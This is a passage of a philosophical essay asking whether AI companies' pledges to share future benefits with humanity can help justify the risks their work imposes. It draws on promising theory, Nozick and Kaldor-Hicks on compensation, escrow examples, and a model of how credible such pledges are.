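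The example of the child also shows that a broken promise can wrong someone who cannot release anyone from it. If the father spends the money on a boat, his daughter has a complaint, but if she had said at three that she didn't want to go to college, he could hardly have treated this as a release. So humanity's inability to release a company from its pledge doesn't mean that breaking the pledge would wrong nobody.

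People who do not yet exist raise the same problem, and they matter here because many of the benefits of AI are supposed to arrive late. A woman could promise her son that she will pay for his first child's education, or she could try to promise the unborn child directly. With Liberto's backward reach, the grandchild can take up the promise at eighteen. Many people also think that a promise to a dying man still binds after his death, when he can neither enjoy the result nor release the person who made it. James Stacey Taylor has used dead and absent recipients to object to theories like Owens's, which depend on the recipient's possible use of authority.

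A vow does not require a recipient. Thomas Aquinas understood religious vows as promises to God, but people who do not believe in God also make vows and oaths. Kyle Fruh argues that an oath is a voluntary obligation with no other party. If so, the company might owe nothing to humanity, as the argument concludes, and still have a duty to keep its pledge. A doctor who ignored her professional oath would likewise do wrong even if no patient had heard her swear it.

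The argument therefore refutes the idea that humanity is a single recipient, at least for now. It does not show that a pledge to humanity has no moral force or that the company owes nothing to particular people.

### Who might be owed instead

The company might owe its duty to each person separately. Contract law distinguishes this from a duty owed to everyone jointly. Page's *The Law Of Contracts* gives the example of a client who promises two lawyers "severally" that he will pay each of them $5,000 if he wins his case. He then dismisses one, and the dismissed lawyer can sue on his own. If the client had owed the debt to the lawyers jointly, the old common-law rule would have let either one release him from the whole debt.

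A joint duty to humanity would be absurd under that rule, because any one person, including the company's own chief executive, could cancel everyone else's claim. With separate duties, each person can waive only their own share. This works well for a pledge of cash or stock. If Anthropic had promised to divide its Public Benefit Fund equally among the world's people, each person would have had a claim to about $9, and someone who disapproved of AI could have declined the money without affecting anyone else.

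It is harder to treat a pledge as owed to particular people when nobody can divide the benefit, as with research into a disease. Perhaps everyone could complain if the company never funded the research, but no single person could release it from the pledge. It is harder still when the company pledges to help "specific populations" it has yet to choose, because until it chooses, nobody can say the benefit was meant for them.

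There is a further reason to think that the company owes the duty to each person exposed to the risk. Darwall argues that the recipient of a promise must already have some standing to make demands on the speaker. People exposed to a risk have that standing, since each may demand that others not endanger her without good reason. Suppose that residents object to the plant at the meeting and the owner answers them by promising the clinic. It would be odd for him to say later that he had promised it to nobody in particular. A company that cites its pledge when people object to the risk is in much the same position, but one that announces a donation without mentioning the risk is not.

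The company might instead owe the duty only to those who relied on the pledge. Judith Jarvis Thomson thought of a promise as an invitation to rely on the speaker, who wrongs the recipient if she accepts and loses something as a result. An engineer who took a lower salary because her employer had promised to give away its shares would have a strong complaint. But on this view a woman in Lagos who has never heard of the company would have none, even though she faces the same extinction risk. A person's claim would depend on whether she follows the news about AI companies and is free to act on it, which has little to do with whether she bears the risk.

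A promise also seems to bind even if no one relies on it. In Scanlon's example of the "guilty secret", which Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023) retells, a man asks you to promise not to repeat an embarrassing story about him. If you promise and then tell the story, you wrong him, even though he would have done nothing differently if you had refused. People exposed to AI risk are often in his position, because they can't escape the risk whether or not they believe the pledge.

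A company may have a duty to keep its pledge even if it owes that duty to no one in particular. Liberman's *The Mental States First Theory of Promising* offers a basis for such a duty, though it is about promises in general. On this account, someone who promises to do something expresses that she has resolved to do it, and a resolution commits her to the act, all else being equal. Expressing the resolution publicly makes her answerable to the standards that apply to people who have really made it. This doesn't depend on what the listeners know or want, so a company could be bound by a pledge that most of humanity had never heard.

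An undirected duty still gives everyone grounds for criticism. A journalist could fairly accuse the company of breaking its word, and its employees could refuse to work on the next model. But nobody would be in the nurse's position, because nobody would have a personal claim to redress. If the chief executive apologised to the world for breaking the pledge, nobody could accept the apology on the world's behalf.

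The last option is to find somebody who can act for the recipients. In the town this is easy, because the council can accept the promise, demand that it be kept, and agree to changes. A national government could do the same for its citizens, and an independent trustee could for a wider group. OpenAI's charter refers to a fiduciary duty to humanity, but such a duty needs someone other than the company to press the claim.

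A representative with the power to release the company from its pledge could also do so in return for too little. The same problem arose on a smaller scale at common law with joint creditors. Page notes that if one of them colluded with the debtor to defraud the others, the courts of equity would set the release aside. A trustee for the public would need a similar check and should not depend on the company for the job.

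### Changing a pledge without asking anyone

If the owner wants to replace the nurse's clinic with a school, he has to ask her. A company that wants to change a pledge to humanity has nobody to ask, so either the pledge can never change or the company can release itself. Both positions are unattractive. Some philosophers accept that vows can never change, but it would be foolish to insist in 2045 that a company keep paying to retrain people for jobs that vanished in 2035. Hobbes identified the problem with self-release when he wrote that a person bound only to himself "is not bound", because whoever can bind can also release.

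International law offers a middle position. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by publicly announcing that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, although no other state had formally accepted the commitment. Under draft United Nations principles on such declarations, a state may not revoke a binding one "arbitrarily". Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on any terms for revocation in the declaration, how far those owed the obligation have relied on it, and whether circumstances have changed fundamentally. These principles apply to states, not companies, but they are a sensible guide to the ethics of changing a public pledge.

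A company that publicly reserved the right to withdraw its pledge can do so without breaking its word. Otherwise, what it owes depends largely on how long people have relied on the pledge. Cancelling it after a day would probably upset few plans, but after ten years charities and governments may have built their budgets around it, and the company would owe them at least long notice.

Only a major change in circumstances should release a company from its pledge, or the pledge would bind only while it was convenient. Raz argued that a promise gives the speaker a reason to keep it and a reason to set aside most considerations against keeping it. On his view, a company could not drop a pledge merely because its share price had dipped or because it had thought of a slightly better use for the money. Bankruptcy could justify dropping the pledge, as could discovering that the promised benefit would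 do serious harm.

A company can change its pledge without anyone's permission if nobody loses by it, for example by doubling each person's payment and altering nothing else. But most real amendments would leave some people worse off, for example by moving money from cash payments to medical research. If the company owed the cash to each person separately, it would wrong everyone whose payment it cut without their agreement, even if the research did more good overall. If it had only an undirected duty, it would wrong nobody in particular, but it would still need a better reason than a change of mind. In either case, it could publish the proposed change in advance and let an independent body decide whether its reasons were good enough.

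## When a promised benefit can count towards justifying a risk

The plant's owner may owe the residents a clinic and still have no good answer when they ask why he is running a dangerous plant beside their homes. Whether he owes the clinic depends on what he said and to whom. Whether promising it helps to justify the plant is a separate question, and developers who answer worries about AI by pointing to its future benefits seem to assume that it does. No company has set out the reasoning in full, but it would have to run something like this:

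1. Anyone who imposes a serious risk on other people needs a justification that they can offer to those people.
2. A large enough benefit to the same people can supply that justification.
3. The developer has promised them such a benefit.
4. So the developer is justified in imposing the risk.

A strict utilitarian would object to premise 1 because, as *Risk Ethics* explains, maximising expected utility is impersonal, so a large enough advantage to one person always justifies another's loss. Others would reject premise 2 when the risk is extinction, because they think no benefit entitles anyone to gamble with everybody's lives. By contrast, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. His models suggest that even a high chance of catastrophe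 is often worth accepting for people alive today. But a patient usually agrees to the operation and benefits if it works, while the people exposed to AI risk have no assurance that they will be asked or that they will share in the gains.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because premise 2 is about a benefit and premise 3 is about the promise of one. The developer also needs the premise that a promised benefit counts as a benefit when somebody has to justify a risk. People don't usually grant this so easily. If a customer promises to pay for a car, for example, the dealer will want either the money or a signed credit agreement before handing over the keys.

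### Compensation that nobody has to pay

Economists have argued for decades about a similar gap, between compensation that could be paid and compensation that is paid. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks each proposed a way to judge policies that help some people and hurt others. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which harmed landowners and made bread cheaper for everyone else. Under the Kaldor-Hicks test, such a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off, even if they never do compensate them.

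Suppose the plant will earn its owner $100 million and the residents would accept the danger for $30 million. The plant passes the test even if the owner pays them nothing, because he could pay them and still have $70 million left. A developer who relied on this test would not need to promise anyone anything, as long as AI was likely to create more wealth than the risk would cost.

The test is defensible when a government applies it to thousands of small decisions, because most people will probably gain from some, lose from others, and end up ahead. That defence does not work for a single enormous risk, because there may be no later decisions to offset the losses.

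Econlib's *When Is a Change a Good Thing?* discusses the test and mentions *Critique of Welfare Economics* by I. M. D. Little, a prominent critic of it. Little argued that nobody should recommend a change without also asking whether it distributes wealth well. Econlib adds that we have no basis for supposing that a $100 benefit to one person exactly offsets a $100 cost to another. Amartya Sen argued that if the winners do compensate the losers, the test is redundant because everyone is at least as well off as before, and that if they don't, it is no comfort to the losers that they could have been paid. *Harming Irreparably* criticises economists for using this test to defend financial liberalisation, which they knew would harm many people, often the most vulnerable.

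Sen's dilemma seems to rule out using hypothetical compensation to satisfy premise 1. The residents are asking why they should live with the danger, and telling them "we could have paid you for it" doesn't really answer their question and is somewhat insulting.

### What actual compensation requires

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick pictured each person's rights as a boundary and asked whether others may cross it without permission if they actually compensate the person afterwards. He defined full compensation as leaving someone no worse off than she would have been if the other person had not acted. Nozick pointed out that a system that allows an act on condition of payment must at least forbid doing the act and refusing to pay. Under such a system, the payment is part of what makes the act permissible.

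Nozick had several reasons for not allowing every act that comes with full compensation. One is that full compensation leaves all the gains with the person who acts. In the example above, $30 million would fully compensate the residents, and the owner would keep the entire surplus of $70 million. If the owner had needed their permission, they could have bargained for some of that surplus. Nozick called the price they would have negotiated "market compensation", and it will usually be higher than full compensation. Another reason is fear. If a stranger tells you that he may break your arm next month and will give you $2,000 if he does, you will probably spend the month afraid, even if $2,000 would cover the injury. Nozick also asked how people can know in advance that they will be able to pay the compensation they end up owing.

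Nozick therefore thought that compensating people afterwards could be enough only if getting their consent beforehand is impossible or very costly and the act does not cause general fear of this kind. AI development seems to meet the first condition, since no company can negotiate with eight billion people, but it meets the second less well.

Nozick found risks harder to deal with than certain harms. A society could forbid a risky act, allow it if the actor compensates those it harms, or allow it if the actor compensates everyone exposed to the risk. Since nobody can compensate the dead, Nozick suggested that compensating everyone exposed might be the next best option when the risk is death. This is the only kind of compensation that could make sense for extinction, and it would have to come before the disaster. He did not find a principled way to say how small a risk must be before it stops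 violating anyone's rights. McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, notes that Peter Railton and Dennis McKerlie also doubted whether such theories of rights could deal with risk.

Nozick also left open whether people may impose risks on others when they have neither the money nor the insurance to cover the harm. He was firmer about pollution, writing that if a society allows a polluting activity because its benefits outweigh its costs, those who benefit "actually should compensate" the people who bear the costs. Kaldor required only that they be able to. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that Nozick's larger case for a minimal state fails at every step, but a reader can reject that case and still accept Nozick's view of compensation.

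According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that everyone has a prima facie right (one that holds unless something outweighs it) not to be put at risk by other people. Something must often outweigh this right, because otherwise nobody could drive in a town where other people live. Hansson calls the problem of determining when the right is outweighed the "exemption problem". Part of his answer is reciprocity, since drivers endanger one another and each gets to drive in return. People can also exchange different kinds of risk and benefit. Exposing a person to a risk can then be acceptable if it belongs to an "equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage".

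The residents do not get to run explosive plants next to the owner's house, so the clinic would have to be what they receive in return for the risk. Hansson's condition applies to each resident, so an average gain for the town is not enough. A resident who cannot reach the clinic is left out of the exchange, however many of her neighbours use it. The system must also actually work to her advantage, and it is doubtful whether an owner's plan for a clinic counts as a system.

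Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, similarly require that people be in a position to enjoy a benefit, not just have a theoretical opportunity to do so. They also argue, on grounds that include human rights and humanity's shared stock of knowledge, that everyone already has a claim to benefit from advanced technology. They mention risk only briefly, as a further reason why compensation might be due. If everyone does have such a claim, a developer that shares its gains may only be giving people what it already owed them. Suppose the owner already owes the town a clinic because he has been using its water for free. Building the clinic would settle that debt, but he would still have to offer the residents something for the danger.

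### Between "could" and "did"

Promised compensation lies between hypothetical and actual compensation. It is more than hypothetical because a particular person has said he will provide a specific benefit. But when the plant starts up, the residents have no more medical care than if the owner had promised nothing. Some promises are also closer to actual compensation than others. Money held by an independent trustee is almost actual compensation, while a company's statement that it "might explore" a payment is barely more than hypothetical.

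Most compensation paid from profits has to go through this middle stage, because the danger begins before the profits do. The fact that nobody has received promised compensation yet is therefore not enough reason to dismiss it.

On the expected-value view, a promise counts only as evidence that the clinic will be built. The best argument for this view is that people have reason to care about how their lives will probably go. Suppose the plant owner in one town has promised nothing but will almost certainly build a clinic because he needs healthy workers, while the owner in another town has promised a clinic but is nearly bankrupt. People in the first town have better prospects, and it would be odd to tell them that their plant is harder to justify because its owner made no promise.

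The view has some ugly results when it is applied to totals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a choice between exposing one person to a 90% chance of being killed and exposing a hundred people to a 1% chance each. Maximising expected utility means endangering the one person, because the expected number of deaths is then 0.9 instead of 1. A defender can avoid this by requiring that each person's own prospects improve, which brings the view close to Hansson's. The defender has more trouble explaining what an owner does wrong if he could build the clinic but keeps the money. If his promise was only evidence, it merely turned out to be misleading, as a weather forecast sometimes does.

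On the promise view, the residents also gain a claim on the owner. He has given up some of his freedom in return for putting them in danger, and that seems to matter even if the promise doesn't make the clinic any more likely. It matters less if he makes the pledge to humanity at large, because it is then doubtful that anyone in particular holds the claim.

But promises are easy to make. If making one adds to the owner's justification, he can apparently justify a more dangerous plant by promising a bigger hospital. A defender of this view can exclude insincere and reckless promises, but a sincere optimist could still justify almost anything. A moral claim to the promised clinic is also a poor substitute for the clinic itself, because a resident with a broken leg needs treatment.

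On the security view, only a secured entitlement counts. One argument for it is that an owner who offers compensation later has in effect taken out a loan. The residents put up with the danger now, and he will pay them for it in ten years. But they never agreed to lend, they hold no collateral and they cannot call in the debt. No bank would accept those terms. The view also fits Nozick's rule against acting and then refusing to pay compensation, because the rule protects people only if they can collect. Nozick simplified his discussion by assuming that compensation would be easy to collect.

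A serious drawback of the security view is that an owner who is 99% certain to build the clinic cannot count it at all towards justifying the plant until somebody can make him build it.

### The escrow case

Suppose two firms run equally dangerous plants in different towns, and each offers every resident of its town $10,000 in ten years. One firm puts the money in escrow, so an independent agent holds it in a bank and must pay it out on the agreed date. There is a 10% chance that the bank will fail and the money will be lost. The other firm keeps its money and promises to pay, and there is a 10% chance that it will break its promise. Residents of both towns have a 90% chance of getting $10,000.

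On the expected-value view, the two offers are equally good. They are also hard to distinguish on the promise view, because both firms have given their word. If anything, the residents with the bare promise would have a stronger complaint if the money never came, but that would be a strange reason to favour their offer. On the security view, only the money in escrow counts towards justifying the risk.

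Most people would probably prefer the escrow. One possible reason is that they doubt the 10% figure for the other firm, which gains by breaking its word. The expected-value view can account for this by lowering the chance of payment. But even if both figures are right, the risk of nonpayment has a different source in each offer. The escrow firm does not control whether the bank fails, and does not get the money back if it does. The other firm has yet to decide whether to pay, and it keeps the money if it reneges. It could remove that risk today by funding its own escrow account. Its managers could hardly defend the offer at the town meeting by saying that it is generous enough to make up for a 10% chance that they will break their promise.

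This is a good reason to think that security matters beyond its effect on the odds, but it does not show that security is all that matters. Suppose the escrow agent uses a bank so shaky that the chance of losing the money is 60%, while the firm that merely promises has a 1% chance of reneging. Residents would be foolish to prefer the escrow. A defender of the security view could reply that an entitlement must be reasonably safe as well as enforceable, but this does not explain why a promise that is 99% likely to be kept should count for nothing.

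A more moderate position fits both versions of the case. An unsecured promise gives some justification for a risk, depending on how believable it is. But if a firm could have secured the benefit at a reasonable cost and decided not to, the promise cannot be its main justification, because the firm chose to leave the residents with a doubt it could have removed. This position is harder to apply to benefits that do not exist yet. A developer cannot put an undiscovered cancer drug in escrow, but it could bind itself now to terms for sharing the drug if it ever finds one.

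### When the wrong happens

Suppose the plant runs for ten years without an accident, and the owner then refuses to build the clinic. He has broken his promise, but it is less clear whether he also wronged the residents by running the plant.

We should judge a decision to take a risk by what the people taking it knew or ought to have known at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing under a single heavy load unless somebody reinforces it. The people in charge decide not to reinforce it, and by luck the bridge holds. Almost nobody believes this was the right decision, as it would be if we judged risks by how they turned out.

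The same principle protects an owner who changes his mind later. If he sincerely intended to build the clinic, and the residents had good grounds to believe him, his refusal in year ten must be judged separately and does not make his conduct in year one wrong. If he never intended to build it, he was wronging the residents from the first day, because he had only the appearance of a justification. On the security view, the timing hardly matters. If he relied on the clinic to justify the risk, he lacked a justification all along, and breaking his promise is a further wrong.

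Nozick's rule treats acting and then refusing to pay as a single forbidden act, and nobody can tell whether the owner is committing it until payment is due. A diner who orders in good faith and later decides to leave without paying did nothing wrong by ordering. But he has done more than break a promise, because he has eaten a dinner he was not entitled to have for free.

The answer affects what the owner has to do next. If he has only broken a promise, he owes the residents a clinic, or its value. If his refusal also undermines his justification for the ten years of danger, they can ask for what they would have charged in advance to accept the danger, which might include a share of the profits. The second remedy seems fairer, because the owner never asked for the residents' consent and offered the clinic in place of it. We can accept that he was not to blame in year one and still think he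 should not keep everything he gained.

AI developers also decide repeatedly whether to take the risk. Each new model may add to it and needs its own justification. If a developer breaks a pledge in 2030, that may not change our judgement of the models it trained in 2027, but the developer can no longer cite the pledge to justify a model it trains in 2031.

Now suppose the owner promised nothing but, after ten safe years, builds the town a clinic out of generosity. Even if the clinic delights the residents and fully compensates them in Nozick's sense, it does not follow that he was justified in exposing them to the danger. If a man takes your savings without asking, bets them on a horse, wins, and gives you back double, you may be glad, but he still had no right to bet your money. Nozick noticed a related problem. If compensation is judged at the time of payment, people who cross others'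 boundaries would gain by paying late, because "time heals wounds".

On the expected-value view there is an exception. If it was already likely in year one that the owner would build a clinic, that likelihood counted in year one, whether or not he had promised anything. Actually building the clinic ten years later adds nothing to the justification. Similarly, a fund that a developer announces in 2026 might compensate people for risks from models it trained in 2024, but it can't have justified training them unless people already had reason in 2024 to expect the fund.

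### Roads, vaccines and political promises

The security view seems to condemn much of what governments ordinarily do. A new road will kill some people over its lifetime, and officials justify it by shorter journeys and more jobs, which no resident can sue for. A vaccination programme will injure a few people, and citizens accept it partly because the government assures them that it will monitor the vaccine and look after anyone it harms. Legislatures can usually cut the pensions they have promised. If only secured entitlements could help to justify a risk, governments would have to stop building roads, or stop justifying them by their expected benefits.

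A defender can reply that these assurances are easier to enforce than a company's pledge. Voters can remove a government that builds the road but not the promised bus service. Voting is a clumsy way to enforce a promise, since one vote covers hundreds of issues, but the people making the promise know they can be voted out. Individuals can also turn to courts and compensation schemes. In the United States, people injured by routine vaccines can claim from a fund financed by a tax on each dose. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) observes that such no-fault schemes, which pay without proof of carelessness, allow rapid deployment in public health while still giving the people affected some recourse. Most vaccinated people also get their protection within weeks, so the main benefit does not depend on anyone keeping a promise.

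The justification for road risks relies more on reciprocity. Most people who face danger from drivers also drive, or ride in ambulances and buy food that came by lorry. The law professor Charles Fried suggested that people would agree to a pool of normal risks, in which each person may impose some risk on others and accepts the same from them. Nozick thought this roughly workable but noted that it fails children who die before they can impose risks of their own.

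AI developers have few of these supports. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, compares AI with aviation, medicines and nuclear power. In those industries too, the public is the most vulnerable group, while engineers, manufacturers and regulators are mainly responsible for prevention. But the study describes comparable mechanisms for AI as "nascent or absent", which leaves vulnerable people with little recourse. There is also little reciprocity, because most people exposed to a risk of extinction from AI cannot impose a similar risk on its developers.

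The reply works, but it changes the security view. Its defender first required an enforceable entitlement to the particular benefit, and now accepts elections, compensation for injuries and a rough balance of risks. These secure people's position in general, but hardly ever secure the bus service. This weaker requirement is more believable, and a developer could try to meet it by pointing out that an elected government can tax and regulate it. The security would then come from the government, not from the developer's pledge. But *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns that state-backed compensation for harm from AI could make the public pay for the losses while companies keep the profits. An American election also gives no security to the nurse in Manila, who is exposed to the same risk but cannot vote in it.

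## How much doubt should reduce the weight of a pledge

If an unsecured pledge can do something to justify a risk, depending on how believable it is, the exposed need some way of deciding how much to take off for doubt. The benefit may never arise, the giver may withhold it, or it may go to other people, and each of these calls for its own estimate. A simple formula combines them:

W = B × p × k × r

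*B* is the benefit that a company pledges to each person. *p* is the chance that the company makes the windfall that would fund the pledge (profits from AI far larger than any company has earned before), and *k* is the chance that it then keeps the pledge. *r* is the share of the money that reaches people exposed to the risk, rather than going to other people or to running the scheme. *W* is what the pledge is worth to one exposed person before anyone knows the outcome.

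Suppose a company endangers a city and pledges $20,000 to each resident if it makes a windfall. Suppose also that the chance of a windfall is 30%, the chance that the company then pays is 40%, and half of the money would reach the residents. The pledge is worth $20,000 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = $1,200 to each resident. A resident who would want $5,000 to accept the danger should find this far too little, even though the pledged amount is four times what she would want.

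The estimate of *p* has to be for the company that made the pledge, because the residents get nothing if AI makes a fortune for a rival that pledged nothing. *k* is harder to estimate, because it applies to a company that has just made a windfall, and no company has yet been in that position. There is some evidence about cheaper commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on theirs, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that AI laboratories revise such commitments unilaterally. But publishing a safety report costs much less than giving away a fifth of a windfall. A resident who thought *k* could be anything from 0.1 to 0.7 would have to value the pledge at anywhere from $300 to $2,100.

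### Why a larger pledge can be worth less

A company guided only by self-interest keeps a pledge only while it would lose more by breaking it than by paying. *k* can therefore fall as the pledge grows instead of staying fixed for each company, so doubling a pledge may not double its worth.

Suppose the company has pledged 20% of its windfall, and breaking the pledge would cost it $5 billion in lost customers, staff and goodwill. If it makes $10 billion, it owes $2 billion, so it does better to pay. If it makes more than $25 billion, it owes more than $5 billion and does better to break the pledge, so the pledge is credible only up to a windfall of $25 billion. That threshold is only illustrative, since some companies already earn more than that in a year and a real AI windfall would be much larger.

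A company would break its pledge once its windfall exceeded the cost of breach divided by the share pledged. If breach costs $5 billion, a company that pledged 40% would break its pledge once its windfall passed $12.5 billion, and one that pledged 10% would do so once its windfall passed $50 billion. Neither would ever pay more than $5 billion. Spreading the payment over ten years would not help much, because a company that stops in the first year saves all ten instalments.

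Outsiders don't know what a breach would cost, which is why they have to think of *k* as a probability. Suppose they think the cost is equally likely to be anything between zero and $10 billion:

| Payment due | Chance that a breach would cost more (*k*) | Payment to expect on average |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 80% | $1.6 billion |
| $5 billion | 50% | $2.5 billion |
| $8 billion | 20% | $1.6 billion |
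| $10 billion or more | 0% | Nothing |

On these assumptions, a pledge of $8 billion is worth no more than a pledge of $2 billion.

A more generous pledge can also leave the city's residents worse off. If the company doubles its pledge to $40,000 each, it would owe $10 billion of a $25 billion windfall instead of $5 billion. If the extra temptation to break the pledge cuts *k* from 0.4 to 0.15, the pledge is worth $40,000 × 0.3 × 0.15 × 0.5 = $900 to each resident, $300 less than before. The residents gain only if *k* stays above 0.2.

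Schelling (1980) made a similar point about threats in *An Essay on Bargaining*. A threat is too large only if its size makes people doubt it, as they might doubt a threat to imprison someone for overtime parking. The problem is worse for promises, because someone whose promise succeeds has to keep it, while someone whose threat succeeds never has to carry it out.

A defender of the company can object that the cost of breach may grow along with the windfall. If customers responded to a broken pledge with a boycott that took a quarter of the company's profits, paying out a fifth would be the better choice however large the profits were. This is correct, so whether *k* falls depends on whether the cost of breach keeps pace with the payment.

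*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks whether the United States could credibly commit not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other countries, and describes a "power shift problem" that could weaken such a commitment. Penalties that look large today may look trivial after AI has produced enormous growth, and a country that dominates all the others has less reason to care what they think of it. The problem is probably less severe for a company, which is still subject to a government, but a very rich company might gain considerable influence over that government.

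### Deciding again once the money is there

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best when made but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate the problem with patents. A government offers inventors a temporary monopoly to encourage invention, but once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it. A government that chose the best policy at each moment would cancel the patent, and inventors who expected this would not bother to invent.

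A pledge to share a windfall has the same structure. In 2026 it may win a company public tolerance for work that people would otherwise try to stop. If the company has finished the work by, say, 2040, it no longer needs that tolerance and would gain nothing from paying except whatever a good reputation is still worth.

This could happen even if the company is neither greedy nor short-sighted. Kydland and Prescott assumed a policymaker who pursues agreed social goals and considers the whole future, and *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey, 2003) calls their result more surprising than the familiar complaint about greedy despots. A well-meaning company might break its pledge in 2040 with a clear conscience because it had decided that its money would save more lives if spent on malaria research than if given to people who were by then quite comfortable.

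The pledge looks weaker than the comparison with inventors suggests. Inventors who distrust the government can stop inventing, so the government loses by being unreliable and has a strong reason to bind itself. People exposed to the risk who don't believe the pledge can campaign for regulation or oppose a new data centre, but they can't withdraw as inventors can. The developer can often carry on anyway, so it has less reason to bind itself.

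### How rulers made their promises believable

The usual remedy is to settle the later decision in advance. Schelling describes several ways a person can commit himself to something he would rather not do when the time comes. He can stake his reputation on it, sign a contract with a third party, or hand the matter to an agent whose pay depends on carrying it out. Schelling also explains how vague terms undo a commitment. If an opponent can show that a word like "productivity" is ambiguous, the audience can't tell whether the person has kept to his position, so he loses little by giving way. A pledge to benefit humanity is even more open to this problem, because "benefiting humanity" is much more ambiguous than "productivity".

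North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, studied rulers who refused to bind themselves to their promises and a later government that had to do so. The Stuart kings of seventeenth-century England used threats to obtain loans and repaid them late. James I borrowed £111,891 in 1604–5, nominally for one year, and still owed £20,363 of it in December 1609. He offered the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to sell only a fixed number, but he sold more, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. In 1640, the government of his son Charles I seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had put in the Tower of London for safety.

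After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and it could no longer dismiss judges for ruling against it. Parliament also agreed to raise enough tax to put the government's finances in order, which removed much of the temptation to cheat. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold in nine years. A war with France gave the Crown a new reason to borrow, but lenders still had to be willing to lend. North and Weingast conclude that lenders now believed the government would honour its agreements.

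The veto worked because it belonged to people who wanted the Crown to keep its agreements. Parliament represented wealth holders, whose property the Stuarts had been taking. An AI company does much less to make its pledge credible if it gives a veto over the pledge to directors it appoints itself.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has applied this reasoning to redistribution. Powerful people can promise to share their wealth later, but the same power lets them change their minds, and nobody can hold them to their word. He and James Robinson used this argument to explain why nineteenth-century European elites who feared revolution gave people the vote. The elites could easily have dropped a promise of future payments once the threat had passed, whereas voters could keep demanding redistribution. If AI developers may become similarly powerful, the people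 exposed to the risk should ask for some control over the money, because a larger promised percentage is a poor substitute.

*The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment on commitment problems of this kind. Groups did better when players had more opportunities to commit, even when the players had to redistribute power to use them. But only large improvements in those opportunities had a significant effect. If the same is true of companies, adding one sympathetic director to a board will not raise *k* by much.

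### Talk and costly signals

Outsiders can't observe *k*, so they have to infer it from what a company says and does. Much of what it says is cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable communication.

The owner of the chemical plant wants the residents to accept the plant whether or not he means to build the clinic, so he will say the same thing at the meeting either way. The residents therefore learn nothing about his intentions from what he says. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare generalize this result to speakers who always want the same response from the listener.

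Talk can still be informative when the two sides' interests partly coincide. If the owner has set aside the money and doesn't mind whether he builds a clinic or a school, he has no reason to mislead the residents about how long each would take. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) reject both the view that such talk is never credible and the view that it generally leads to efficient results.

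A costly signal is more persuasive when an insincere person would be less willing to pay for it. Suppose that the owner gives the local school $1 million, which he can't get back, on the day the plant opens. Patell and Guest argue that such sunk costs are a poor way for a state to show restraint, since an aggressive state has more to gain from being trusted and would also pay them. The same is true of the owner. The gift buys him the residents' tolerance whether or not he is sincere, and if he is insincere, he also saves the cost of the clinic. The residents can count the $1 million as a benefit, but they should not treat it as proof that the clinic will follow.

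Costs that depend on the owner's later conduct are better evidence. He could deposit $5 million with an independent agent, who would return it if the clinic opened by a certain date and give it to the town if not. Patell and Guest consider such deposits among the more promising signals, though unfamiliar ones between states. The deposit has to be large enough to affect whether the pledge is kept. In the example of the city, adding a $5 billion deposit to $5 billion in lost goodwill would make the 20% pledge credible up to a windfall of $50 billion instead of $25 billion. Few developers could spare that much before the windfall.

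### What can raise the chance of payment

Defenders of voluntary pledges can reasonably reply that companies deal with the same customers, investors and officials year after year, so the harm to a company from breaking a pledge can keep growing long after press coverage ends. Schelling observes that a union with many negotiations under way can stake its reputation more convincingly than an employer who deals with only one union. A developer that sells to governments in fifty countries is in a similar position to the union.

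Reputation gives least protection when a promisor is desperate or no longer needs anybody's trust. North and Weingast explain that kings whose survival was at stake in a war cared little about being able to borrow again in ten years. Medieval states mostly honoured their debts but tended to repudiate them when a more plentiful source of funds appeared. Edward I of England, for example, confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale. Likewise, reputation gives little protection when a developer is about to run out of cash or has become too rich to need outside investors.

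People also keep promises because they think they should. In *The Political Coase Theorem*, players with few means of committing themselves cooperated more than the theory predicted. An honest chief executive would likewise be reluctant to break her word. But laboratory stakes are tiny compared with a windfall, and her reluctance may not grow in proportion to the money.

Employees can make a breach even more damaging to the company. A few hundred researchers who joined because of its stated purpose could do serious harm by resigning, particularly while rivals were competing to hire them. The threat of resignation is less effective if they own shares that would be worth more after a breach, and it would have almost no effect if AI systems could do their jobs.

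Public law does not depend on goodwill inside the company. A legislature could require companies to carry out their published pledges, which would raise *k* directly, or tax the windfall, which would produce a benefit even if no company had pledged one. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) argues that broad sharing depends on institutions such as taxation, public ownership and the capacity to prevent avoidance, however capable the technology becomes. A tax would not reach profits that a company had moved abroad, and a national government would probably spend most of the revenue on its own citizens, so *r* could be close to zero for people exposed to the risk in other countries.

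### Successors, buyers and creditors

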